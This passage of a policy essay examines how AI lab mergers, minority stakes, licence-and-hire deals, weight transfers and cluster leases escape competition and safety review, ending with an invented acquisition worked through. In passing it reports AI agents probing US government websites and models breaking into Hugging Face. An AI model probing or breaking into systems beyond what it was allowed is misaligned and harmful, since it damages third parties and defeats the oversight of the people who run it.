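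The risk also depends on which teams merge, even when the same number of teams remain. When every team's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by their enmity, *e*. If it took more precautions, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. For example, if three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader sets its safety at 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader buys the second team, its lead grows to at least 0.5 and the risk falls to 50% or less. But if the two weaker teams merge and their combined capability is 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

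The model also has no regulator. Suppose one could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9. With *µ* and *e* at 1, every team would choose exactly 0.9, and the risk would be 10% whether there were two, three or five teams. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a related argument for requiring a regulator's approval before a developer may sell a frontier model. One reason it gives is that intense competition can lead to careless work, but its remedy, setting requirements for the models, does not depend on how many companies make them.

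A merger of two American developers might not end the most important race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries. Few of those projects were near the frontier. Still, an American regulator that approved a merger to slow the race would have no power over foreign competitors.

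### When rivals can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which teams share each round's profits according to their speed. A team that skips precautions works faster but earns nothing from a round if others find out. If it works twice as fast as a careful team but has a 50% chance of being caught, its expected share is no larger than a careful team's usual share. This holds for any number of teams, so better detection can protect safety without a merger.

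Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause development at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research. While it is ahead, a disaster may happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

Whether the firms race depends on how high the risk is compared with the profit from moving faster. In one example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the risk measure is below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Above 1, always racing at full speed is not an equilibrium, because a firm would rather slow down even if its rival did not. Between 0.5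 and 1, the firms may either race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

A market with two firms can therefore be either cautious or reckless. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research makes a safe pace easier to maintain. A safety regulator could help by funding such research, whether or not the firms merge.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader that discovers a close rival cuts its precautions. In the newer model, secrecy is dangerous because a developer that can hide a more powerful AI system for months can build a large lead before its rival reacts, and so has more reason to speed up. The newer model is closer to how developers work today, since they use AI systems internally before releasing them. However, it covers only two firms, so it cannot show what happens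 when a third disappears.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game in which each player chose every round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference.

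The researchers also ran tests they had not planned in advance. Players more often chose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, with odds 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the most detailed analyses. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The players were individuals in a short game, each with only one opponent. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that a company's position in the race affects its caution, but it did not test the effect of the number of competitors.

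### Dangers of concentration

When fewer companies hold dangerous model weights, thieves have fewer places to steal them from. If four companies hold equally dangerous models and each has an independent 5% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 19%. With three companies it is about 14%, and with one it is 5%. A regulator concerned only with theft might therefore prefer a monopoly, as long as the monopolist guarded its weights at least as well as the other companies would have.

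Other dangers grow with concentration. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on one developer's model, a single fault can affect them all at the same time. The government would also find it harder to suspend that model than if its users could switch to another developer's.

Concentration may also put too much power in a few hands. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of large numbers of soldiers and officials. This danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of everyone else, so a merger that, in the racing model, gives the leader time for precautions could also increase the danger of a coup.

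Rivals also watch each other. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, which a merged company could not have done. Employees who think their company is careless can move to a competitor, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. The nursing-home research offers some evidence that competition can discipline an owner. According to Gupta and colleagues, a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private-equity purchases increased the availability of nurses in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones.

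Mergers can also cause accidents when the companies are badly integrated, as happened on the American railways, but a regulator can require an integration plan without deciding how many companies the market should have.

### The pauses and appeals of 2026

Leading developers slowed down at times in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, and the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

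These pauses are hard to explain if competition always pushes precautions down to the minimum. They are easier to explain if developers expect to pay for their own accidents, as the owner of a reactor would. But the pauses were limited, and at least OpenAI's came after something had gone wrong. They may reflect a fear of lawsuits or new laws more than a willingness to give up a lead. A pause of a few weeks is also weak evidence of what a company would do if it were a year from a decisive breakthrough with a rival close behind.

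In the same month, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort. If these executives are sincere, they believe that none of them can safely slow down alone, which is the problem the racing models describe. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The executives and their critics could both be right, since a rule that slows everyone equally also preserves the leaders' advantage.

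Laboratories could cooperate on safety without merging. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that competing laboratories should be able to test models together, share incident reports and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. He thinks fear of antitrust law may discourage such agreements even where they would be legal, and proposes guidance and legal protection for them. An agreement to pause would still restrict competition, so it would need limits and supervision. But the companies could end it if it failed, while a merger is very hard to undo.

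### What the regulator should do with market information

A safety regulator should learn about market structure, including how far the buyer is ahead of its closest competitor, whether the sale would bring a weaker rival within reach of the leader, and how many important services depend on the companies' models. The competition authority will already have most of this information. The regulator could use it to decide where to send inspectors after the sale, or how quickly a developer must report a new internal model. The evidence from the models and the experiment is strong enough for these purposes, because a mistake would do little harm beyond inspecting one company more often than necessary.

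A regulator would need much stronger evidence to refuse a sale because it would leave too many or too few developers. It would have to show that this change in the market would make a serious accident more likely, and that enforcing a minimum standard on all developers could not prevent the accident. Existing models of how market concentration affects safety cannot establish this, because small changes in their assumptions reverse the result. The risk of stolen weights is also a reason to prefer fewer developers, while the risk of a widely shared AI model failing is a reason to prefer more. It would be more persuasive to compare safety incidents before and after several AI mergers with incidents at developers that did not merge, but collecting those records may take decades.

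Dependence on a single model is an exception. A merger could leave hospitals or power companies with no substitute for a model the regulator might have to suspend. In that case, the regulator can identify the services at risk and ask for a backup. It could impose this as a safety condition in a safety-only review, without judging prices or how many competitors there should be.

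## Which transfers neither kind of regulator sees

A second competition review takes time and money, but when a transfer falls outside every review, a frontier model can have a new controller before any authority knows about it. Many of the largest deals between AI developers and technology companies have not been ordinary acquisitions. In *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, Vaithyanathan (2026) counted eight such deals that competition authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed since late 2023. The authorities placed nearly all of them outside merger law.

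The last column of the table includes New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, but no bills.

| Form of transfer | Merger control | Security screening | AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | UK, if it brings material influence; US, for a large purchase of voting shares; EU, only if it brings control | US, for some foreign investors; UK, with advance approval above 25% | New York can learn of larger holders afterwards |
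| Exclusive compute contract | UK, if the developer becomes dependent enough | Rarely | No |
| Licence with mass hiring | The UK, Germany and Brazil have treated one as a merger; no automatic US filing | UK; in the US, mainly export controls | Only the duties of whoever trains models |
| Sale or licence of weights | US, for an outright sale or exclusive licence above the threshold; usually not for a copy | UK; US export controls, for foreign buyers | Doubtful if the buyer does no training |
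| Lease of a cluster | Rarely | UK; US export rules, for some foreign tenants | Only if the tenant trains a frontier model |
| Sale in insolvency | As for other sales, but the price may be below the threshold | As for other sales | New York can learn of it afterwards |

### Minority stakes and compute contracts

In the United States, the buyer of a large block of voting shares must notify the authorities even if it gains no control, unless it holds 10% or less purely as an investment. Non-voting shares need no filing, and a loan that converts into shares needs none until it converts. A stake in a limited liability company needs a filing only if it gives the buyer a right to half the profits or half the assets. OpenAI ran its business through such a company until October 2025, so an investor could put in billions without a filing.

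The EU reviews a stake only if it gives the investor control. In 2024 the Commission concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. In November 2023 Germany's competition authority had also declined to review the partnership. It thought Microsoft had gained significant influence in 2019, when OpenAI did hardly any business in Germany.

A security review of a small stake depends mostly on the investor's nationality. CFIUS can examine a foreign investor's minority stake in a company with critical technology if the stake brings a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to secret technical information.

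A compute contract can give the supplier as much influence as shares would, because a laboratory that can rent chips from only one company can't easily defy it. An outsider buying $135 million of a laboratory's voting shares might have to notify the government, but a contract to buy services does not normally require a merger filing, whatever its size. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, reported that OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services (Microsoft, 2025).

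The UK's material-influence test is the most flexible of these rules. Weil, a law firm that advises companies on mergers, explains that the CMA would count an exclusive supply agreement as a source of influence if it locked in a developer or limited how the developer could sell its technology. The CMA applied this approach in a series of AI cases.

| Partnership | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
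| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, which the CMA cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no new change of control |

The Google case depended partly on timing. Google's investments were public in 2023, but the CMA first wrote to the companies in June 2024, well after its four-month limit would normally have expired. The CMA argued that the period had restarted because the companies signed a new version of an unpublished side letter that August. Weil objects that the letter seems to have made no difference to the result, and worries that a minor document could now reopen any old partnership. But the CMA had learned of the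 letter only through its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, so an authority that relies on public information may not know what rights an investor has.

In the four cases where the CMA lacked jurisdiction, the companies waited between two and fifteen months to find that out. The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* reports the opposite complaint from Foxglove, a digital-rights group, which said the OpenAI decision showed the CMA had been "defanged".

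### Why the UK did not review Microsoft and OpenAI

Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control in UK law. The next is the ability to control a company's policy in practice (de facto control), and the highest is a controlling interest. The CMA can review a move from one level to the next, but not an increase in influence within a level. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) applies this rule to an investor that gained material influence early.

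1. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and gained material influence. The CMA saw no reason to investigate, because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK.
2. In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion. It sent the CMA a briefing note, and the CMA decided that the level of control had not changed.
3. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and Microsoft helped him return. The CMA suspected that Microsoft now controlled OpenAI's policy and opened an inquiry in December.
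4. In January 2025, with the inquiry still open, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power.
5. In March 2025 the CMA found "a high degree of material influence" but no de facto control. By then it was years too late to review the step taken in 2019.

The CMA examined three possible sources of Microsoft control over OpenAI. Microsoft was the largest investor, with more than $13 billion, but it could not appoint a director, and OpenAI had raised money from other investors. Microsoft's hold over computing power let it put considerable pressure on OpenAI, though less after January 2025. It also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In 2023, OpenAI discussed working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead, although a deal to put ChatGPT on Apple's devices did.

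The evidence on Altman's return was mixed too. Microsoft learned of his dismissal less than an hour before the public announcement. It then offered jobs to him and all of OpenAI's staff, and the CMA thought he might not have returned without this support. But Microsoft was not the only source of pressure, since most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign.

The finding seems fair on this evidence, and the CMA stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of harming competition. The weakness is in the law, because "material influence" covers everything from a modest say to influence just short of control. Microsoft could therefore move from one end of that range to the other without facing a new review.

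The companies changed their agreement again in October 2025. After OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the new corporation and no longer had a right of first refusal over new computing capacity. The 2023 agreement was due to end in 2030, but Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run through 2032 and include any models developed after artificial general intelligence is reached. Its rights to confidential research methods end sooner, but Microsoft states that these methods do not include model weights, so its rights to the weights continue.

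Microsoft (2026) announced that a further amendment in April 2026 made the licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell through any cloud company. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also winding down the transfer of frontier research that Microsoft does not need for its products.

For a competition authority, these changes mostly reduce the problem, because OpenAI depends less on Microsoft. A safety regulator would see less improvement, because Microsoft will have rights to some of the world's most capable weights for longer than before, and making its licence non-exclusive does not make those weights more secure. The regulator would want to know whether Microsoft holds copies, who can access them, and whether Microsoft must follow OpenAI's safety framework when it uses them.

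### Licences combined with mass hiring

In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Inflection stayed in business as a separate company. Four authorities considered whether this was a merger.

| | Was it a merger? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | The CMA cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor |
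| EU | The Commission thought so, but Inflection's sales were too small for an EU review | Seven member states asked the Commission to review it anyway, then withdrew their requests |
| Germany | Yes | The authority could not review it, because Inflection did too little business there |
| Brazil | Yes in substance, but sales were too small for compulsory notification | The authority ordered Microsoft to notify it, then cleared the deal |

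The CMA reasoned that the team, its know-how and the licence together gave Microsoft the ability Inflection had previously had to develop models and chatbots. Weil calls this a significant expansion of the CMA's practice, although the CMA had already said in its guidance that a transfer of staff alone might be enough.

The EU case ended because of a September 2024 judgment about the genetics company Illumina. The Court of Justice ruled that member states may not refer a deal to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. The states that had referred Inflection then withdrew their requests.

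Brazil took much longer. On 13 May 2026, its competition tribunal gave Microsoft 30 days from publication to notify the deal, under a clause that covers transactions below the usual thresholds, according to CADE's *Ata da 265ª Sessão Ordinária de Julgamento* (2026), the minutes of the session. Microsoft had complied by 24 June, according to Baumert's *Microsoft-Inflection AI deal set for Brazil CADE fast‑track review* (2026). The authority later cleared the deal without restrictions, MLex reported in *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*. By then, the engineers had worked for Microsoft for more than two years, so a refusal could hardly have restored the old Inflection.

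At the same session, the tribunal dismissed a similar case in which Google had licensed technology from Character.AI and hired some of its specialists. CADE said it based the decision partly on the time that had passed and on whether a late review would be proportionate and useful. It added that future deals of this kind would not get automatic approval, and opened inquiries into Google's deals with Windsurf and Hume AI.

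In these four jurisdictions, the unusual form of the Inflection deal mattered less than the small size of Inflection's local business. Rewriting only the definition of a merger would therefore leave much of the gap open.

The form of a deal matters more in the United States. A non-exclusive licence and a set of job offers do not normally require a merger filing. The government can still sue if the result harms competition, and under its rules it must ignore any device that companies use to avoid filing. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in January 2026 that his agency had begun to examine such deals. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have called them "de facto mergers".

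In the best-known case, in December 2025, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running trained models, and hired Groq's chief executive and chief operating officer. Press reports put the value at about $17 billion or $20 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal*. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 10 September, in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, that the department was looking into whether the companies had used a licence and hires to avoid antitrust review.

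The department has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The Indian Express cites unnamed sources who think a fine is possible and an order to undo the deal unlikely. The penalty for failing to file is about $53,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year, which is roughly 0.1% of the reported price. A company that wanted to avoid a long review might willingly pay that. According to later reports, from the end of October, officials have also asked whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. They have announced no decision. Groq still operates as a business, selling cloud services, and was raising $350 million in August.

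A licence-and-hire deal with a frontier laboratory could create a danger that a competition inquiry would miss. The buyer gets the researchers, but the laboratory keeps its copy of the weights and may have few people left to guard them. If it has also stopped training models, safety laws triggered by training may no longer cover it. A safety regulator would have to inspect both companies, and the laboratory, though smaller, might need more attention.

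### Copies of weights and leased computers

US merger rules can treat the sale or exclusive licence of a model as an asset purchase. A non-exclusive licence generally needs no filing, whatever the price, because the developer can still use and license the model. In the UK and the EU, merger control would usually apply only if the weights amounted to a business, with customers or sales of its own. The weights alone may not qualify, however dangerous the model is.

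British ministers can call in the transfer of a copy if they see a security risk. CFIUS reviews acquisitions of businesses, so a licence alone generally falls outside its powers, even when the buyer is foreign. The United States relies on export controls instead. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to the control list. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May, then imposed controls on two Anthropic models a year later.

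Leasing a cluster is even less visible, because the data centre's owner stays the same. Merger authorities rarely treat a lease as an acquisition unless the tenant in effect takes over a business. British ministers can review a lease, because their powers cover a person who gains the use of an asset. The US rule of November 2026 covers one group of foreign tenants, Chinese developers that rent chips abroad.

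State safety laws may not cover a data-centre tenant that only runs a model someone else developed. With enough chips, such a tenant could run thousands of copies of a stolen or purchased model, and the data-centre company might be the only outsider that knew.

### Sales in insolvency

Merger control applies when a bankrupt company is sold, though in many bankruptcy sales US authorities have only 15 days for their first inquiry. If the price is low enough, the deal doesn't have to be filed. The winning bid for Character.AI's app and business was $24.7 million, less than a fifth of the US filing threshold. A whole frontier laboratory would surely cost more, but its creditors might get the best price by selling the chips to one buyer and a copy of the weights to another.

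Insolvency is at least a public process. Creditors, governments and competitors can read the proposed terms and object before a judge, as the attorneys general did in Character.AI's case. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic in 2024, the court papers listed the buyers, the largest of which was an Abu Dhabi investor. A private sale of similar shares might have gone unnoticed. But the court mainly tries to ensure a fair price for creditors, so it will not look for weak security unless somebody with a right to be heard raises the matter.

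### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Some deals clearly fall under merger control. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investors would receive about $11.9 billion, and employees who join Nvidia would receive up to $1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia says the platform has more than 18 million users, 200,000 companies and at least 3 million models, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

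The Justice Department has begun to ask questions, as Teleborsa's *Nvidia, rumours* (2026) reported on 28 October from a Reuters story. According to NDTV, which carried the story, officials want to know:

- whether Nvidia would capture a fundamental distribution point for AI
- how it could use the platform to harm competitors
- whether owning the platform would give it leverage over others
- who competes with Hugging Face.

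These are sensible questions for a competition authority. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, and a platform that steered users towards models tuned for those chips could weaken other chipmakers. Nvidia has promised that the platform will stay open and will not require Nvidia chips. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and the department has not said whether it will oppose the deal.

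A safety regulator would have a different list.

- **Private models.** Companies also use Hugging Face's tools to work on models they do not publish. Would Nvidia's staff gain access to them, and how well would Nvidia protect them?
- **Tampering.** Who will check uploads for malicious code, and can users tell whether a file really comes from the developer named on it?
- **Removal.** Who decides when a model is too dangerous to share? Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, which gives it a reason to leave a popular one up.
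- **Attacks.** What has the platform repaired since OpenAI's models broke into it in July, and would a new owner disclose the next attack as readily?
- **Dependence.** If the platform had to close for a week, could hospitals and companies get the models they rely on elsewhere?

The Justice Department could examine dependence, because it affects competition, and could examine access to private models if Nvidia might learn a rival's secrets. It has no grounds to oppose the deal over malicious uploads. CFIUS has no role, because both companies are American. The California and New York safety laws concern those who train frontier models, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models made by others. If Nvidia's own models brought it under those laws, its duties would not obviously extend to the millions of other models on the platform. CAISI and the European AI Office have no role in approving the sale.

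British ministers could ask some of these questions, since the platform has British users. They can intervene over national security but have no duty to check how safe the platform will be. Cybersecurity authorities may also be able to inspect the platform as a hosting service, whoever owns it. The purchase will get a serious competition review, but none of these bodies has a clear duty to examine safety before the deal closes.

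### The duty to report who holds the weights

For a little over a year, the US government had the authority to collect much of the missing information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful "dual-use" models. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, the reports had to cover how the companies trained and protected these models, how the models performed in safety tests, and who owned and possessed the weights.

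A regulator needs to know both who owns a model and who holds its weights. If a developer sells its shares to a new parent but keeps the weights on the same computers, only the owner changes. If it instead licenses a copy to a cloud company, the owner stays the same but a second company now holds the weights. The reports should have shown both kinds of change, including those that merger law doesn't cover. They should also have listed Microsoft for any covered OpenAI model whose weights it held.

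A separate part of the order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or between 50,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the calculations. A company that bought such a cluster would have had to report it even if it trained no models on it. It is less clear whether a company that rented one would have had to.

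The order had other gaps. Only developers had to report on model weights, so a buyer that did no training did not have to report a resale. The initial threshold for models was 10²⁶ training operations, which few if any released models had passed while the order was in force. The order gave the department no power to stop a transfer. The department said that by January 2024 it had begun to require reports, but it published few details, so outsiders cannot tell what it learned.

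President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a replacement. New York's disclosure rule will reveal owners but not everyone who holds a copy of a model. The order's legal basis was disputed because it relied on a power in the Defense Production Act that the government had mostly used for one-off industry surveys. According to the memorandum, the public arguments against the order were weak, but a permanent reporting duty was indeed unusual. A statute would settle the question of legal authority, and a new president could not revoke it.

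### How wide the trigger should be

A trigger is an event that obliges the parties to notify a regulator or lets the regulator open a review. The simplest way to close the gaps would be to broaden the trigger for every company, so that any stake or long contract in AI counted. Vaithyanathan, who favours earlier intervention, accepts that a test broad enough to catch scattered influence would also catch ordinary investment. A young laboratory might then have to notify a regulator each time it raised money or changed cloud company. The British cases show that an inquiry can last more than a year and end with the authority finding that it has no power to act.

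Another design leaves the general threshold alone and lets the authority call in selected deals below it. Brazil did this with Inflection. Italy used a similar power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI chips, to the European Commission, which cleared it. CADE points out that opening such an inquiry does not mean that a deal is harmful or even that the parties must notify it, so most investors file nothing. But the authority has to hear about the deal first, which is least likely for a private licence. It may also act long after the staff or the weights have moved, so this power suits competition cases better than safety cases.

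A third design covers very few companies but looks closely at what the new party can do. It would apply only to frontier developers and their weights, and would depend on particular rights instead of a percentage of shares. The parties would have to notify the safety regulator before anyone outside the developer

- received a copy of frontier weights that it could use for its own purposes, or a right to demand one
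- gained the power to decide whether the developer releases, changes or withdraws a frontier model
- hired most of the people who secure or test its models
- gained the power to cut off so much of its computing capacity that it could not keep its safety commitments.

A pension fund with 8% of the shares and none of these rights would not have to file. Microsoft would have had to file in 2019 if its first agreement gave it such rights to a model that counted as frontier. If ten developers each made 20 such agreements a year, the regulator would receive 200 notices, far fewer than the US competition agencies receive. Most would need only a short check. The law should also count linked agreements together, so that a company could not avoid filing by splitting one deal into a licence, a supply contract and a set of job offers.

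The competition authority does not need the same trigger as the safety regulator, because it looks for influence over what a company sells, to whom and at what price. It can usually ignore a deal too small to affect a market, but such a deal can still be dangerous if it transfers model weights.

| Deal | Would the competition authority need notice? | Would the safety regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| A fund buys 8% of a frontier developer, with no special rights | Perhaps, if it also owns part of a rival | No |
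| A cloud company becomes a developer's only supplier | Yes | Yes, if it could stop safety work by cutting off the chips |
| A small company buys a copy of frontier weights for $50 million | Probably not | Yes |
| A chipmaker licenses another's designs and hires its leaders, as with Groq | Yes | Probably not |
| Nvidia buys Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, but only if the law also covers platforms that host weights |

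A single trigger would have to be wide enough for both purposes, so each regulator would receive many notices it did not need. A shared form would take less work. The parties would answer one set of questions about shares, contracts, staff, weights and computers, and each regulator would apply its own trigger to the answers. The law would need to let the regulators exchange confidential information. Such an exchange would also have helped the CMA find the side letter sooner.

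The law needs to define a transfer of weights carefully, because developers regularly copy their weights to rented data centres. If every new copy needed approval, the regulator would spend its time reviewing routine hosting. The law could exempt a copy if the developer alone decides how it is used and the host meets a published security standard. Approval would then be needed when the host gained its own right to use the model, as Microsoft has with OpenAI's.

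No trigger of this kind can help once a developer publishes its weights, because anyone can download them and there is no buyer to review. A safety regulator that wanted to prevent such transfers would need power over the release itself.

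## When the two reviews disagree: one acquisition worked through

When a deal triggers both reviews, the competition authority and the safety regulator may make incompatible demands. No frontier developer has yet been in this position, so the deal below is invented.

### The deal

Northgate, a cloud company, agrees to buy Larch, a frontier developer that rents computing power from it, for $40 billion. The example assumes the following:

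- Northgate also rents chips to three other frontier developers, and two of them get more than half their computing power from it.
- The price includes the weights of Larch's best model and a cluster of 100,000 chips that Larch owns.
- Larch keeps its weights at two sites. In the month after the sale, Northgate plans to copy them to eight more data centres so that the model runs closer to customers.
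- Northgate plans to merge Larch's security team into its own and cut a third of the jobs.

Both companies are American, so CFIUS has no role. A real deal of this size would also need approvals abroad, which the example leaves out.

Northgate has no frontier model, so the sale leaves the number of developers unchanged. The competition concern is that Northgate would start to compete with its customers. It could give them fewer chips, or work out from their orders when they plan to train a new model.

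Whether Northgate would profit from cutting off a rival depends on how scarce chips are. Suppose Northgate makes $1 billion a year from renting chips to one rival, and that without them the rival would lose business that earns $3 billion a year in profit. If a tenth of that business moved to Larch, Northgate would gain $300 million, far less than the lost rent. But if other customers were waiting for chips, Northgate could rent the rival's chips to them and lose perhaps $100 million, so cutting off the rival would be profitable. The competition authority would therefore spend much of its inquiry on the market for chips.

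The safety concern is that the copies and the job cuts could make theft more likely. If each site had an independent 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would rise from about 4% with two sites to about 18% with ten. A smaller security team could also increase the risk at each site.

| View | Who receives notice | Test | Who can stop the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition authorities only | The Justice Department and the FTC | Effect on competition | A court, usually at an agency's request |
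| Separate safety-only review | The same two agencies and the safety regulator | Effect on competition; separately, whether Northgate is fit to hold and run the models | A court on competition, or the safety regulator on safety |
| Public-interest test | The safety regulator, which asks the attorney general for a report | Safety and competition weighed together | The safety regulator, or a court if the Justice Department sues |
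| One deciding authority | That authority, which asks the others for advice | Whatever single test the law sets | That authority, subject to appeal |

If only the competition authorities reviewed the deal, Northgate could promise its customers a steady supply of chips, close the sale and make the eight copies. The safety regulator would then have to try to recall the copies.

In a safety-only review, the regulator would apply the criteria described earlier, such as the security of the handover and the size of the safety staff. It would probably object to Northgate's plans more than to Northgate itself, so it would likely approve the acquisition with conditions.

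Under a public-interest test, the regulator might accept a weaker promise about chips in return for better security. A single deciding authority could make the same trade if its test covered both chips and security. The test in today's merger law does not cover both.

### Reviews in sequence and in parallel

The calendar below assumes that the competition review takes 360 days, close to the recent American average for difficult cases. The first inquiry takes 30 days, the companies need 240 to answer the second request, and the authority takes 90 to finish and negotiate.

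This example assumes that the safety review takes 150 days, which is realistic judging by two reactor transfers. The NRC approved the sale of the Clinton plant in Illinois 124 days after the application, according to its *Order Approving Transfer of License and Conforming Amendment* (1999). It took 181 days to approve a transfer that included the Perry plant in Ohio, and a month later it had to issue a corrected approval, the *Order Superceding Order of November 15, 2005 Approving Transfer of Licenses* (2005).

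| Day | One after the other | At the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Northgate notifies the competition authority | Northgate notifies both authorities |
| 30 | The in-depth competition inquiry begins | The in-depth competition inquiry begins |
| 150 | | The safety regulator gives a provisional decision |
| 300 | | The competition authority shows its draft remedy to the safety regulator |
| 330 | | The safety regulator replies |
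| 360 | The competition authority decides, and the safety review begins | Both authorities decide, and the sale can close |
| 510 | The safety regulator decides, and the sale can close | |

Parallel reviews save 150 days here, and more if the authorities disagree about a remedy. If the safety regulator rejected the competition remedy on day 510, the competition authority would have to reopen its case. If that took 60 days, the sale would close on day 570, seven months later than with parallel reviews.

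Running the reviews in parallel saves much less time on an easy deal. If the competition authority cleared the sale after 30 days, the companies would wait 180 days with reviews in sequence and 150 with reviews in parallel, compared with 30 if there were no safety review. The safety regulator would need a short first inquiry of its own to clear harmless deals quickly.

If the competition authority went to court and stopped the sale, the safety regulator would have wasted about five person-years on its parallel review, by the earlier estimate for a contested case. That loss is small compared with leaving a frontier laboratory's ownership unsettled for another five months.

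An early safety approval can also go out of date. In the parallel calendar, for example, Northgate could lose its head of security between day 150 and day 360. At Clinton, the NRC dealt with the risk of an outdated approval by making its approval lapse if the companies did not complete the transfer by the end of 2000, unless they showed good cause for an extension. The companies also had to give at least seven business days' notice of the closing date. An AI regulator could use such a notice period for a final inspection before the weights moved.

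### When one authority clears the deal and the other refuses

Suppose the competition authority accepts Northgate's promise to keep supplying its customers, but the safety regulator refuses the sale because Northgate insists on all eight copies. Or suppose the safety regulator is satisfied but the competition authority wants to stop the sale. The law could settle either dispute in several ways.

| Rule | If one authority refuses | If their conditions conflict | Main cost |
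|---|---|---|---|
| Either may block | No sale | No sale, unless one authority changes its conditions | A small objection can defeat a large benefit |
| Safety prevails | A safety refusal is final; a competition refusal stands unless the law lets a safety approval override it | The safety condition stands, and the competition authority looks for another remedy | Customers may pay for a small gain in safety |
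| Joint conditions | No sale, unless the two can agree on conditions | The authorities negotiate one list | Time, and the risk of deadlock |
| A court or minister decides | The court or minister rules on the refusal | The court or minister chooses or rewrites the conditions | Delay in court; political pressure on a minister |

A rule that lets either reviewer block the deal suits the first dispute, because Northgate can solve the problem by giving up the copies. The second dispute is harder if Larch is running out of money and only Northgate could protect the weights.

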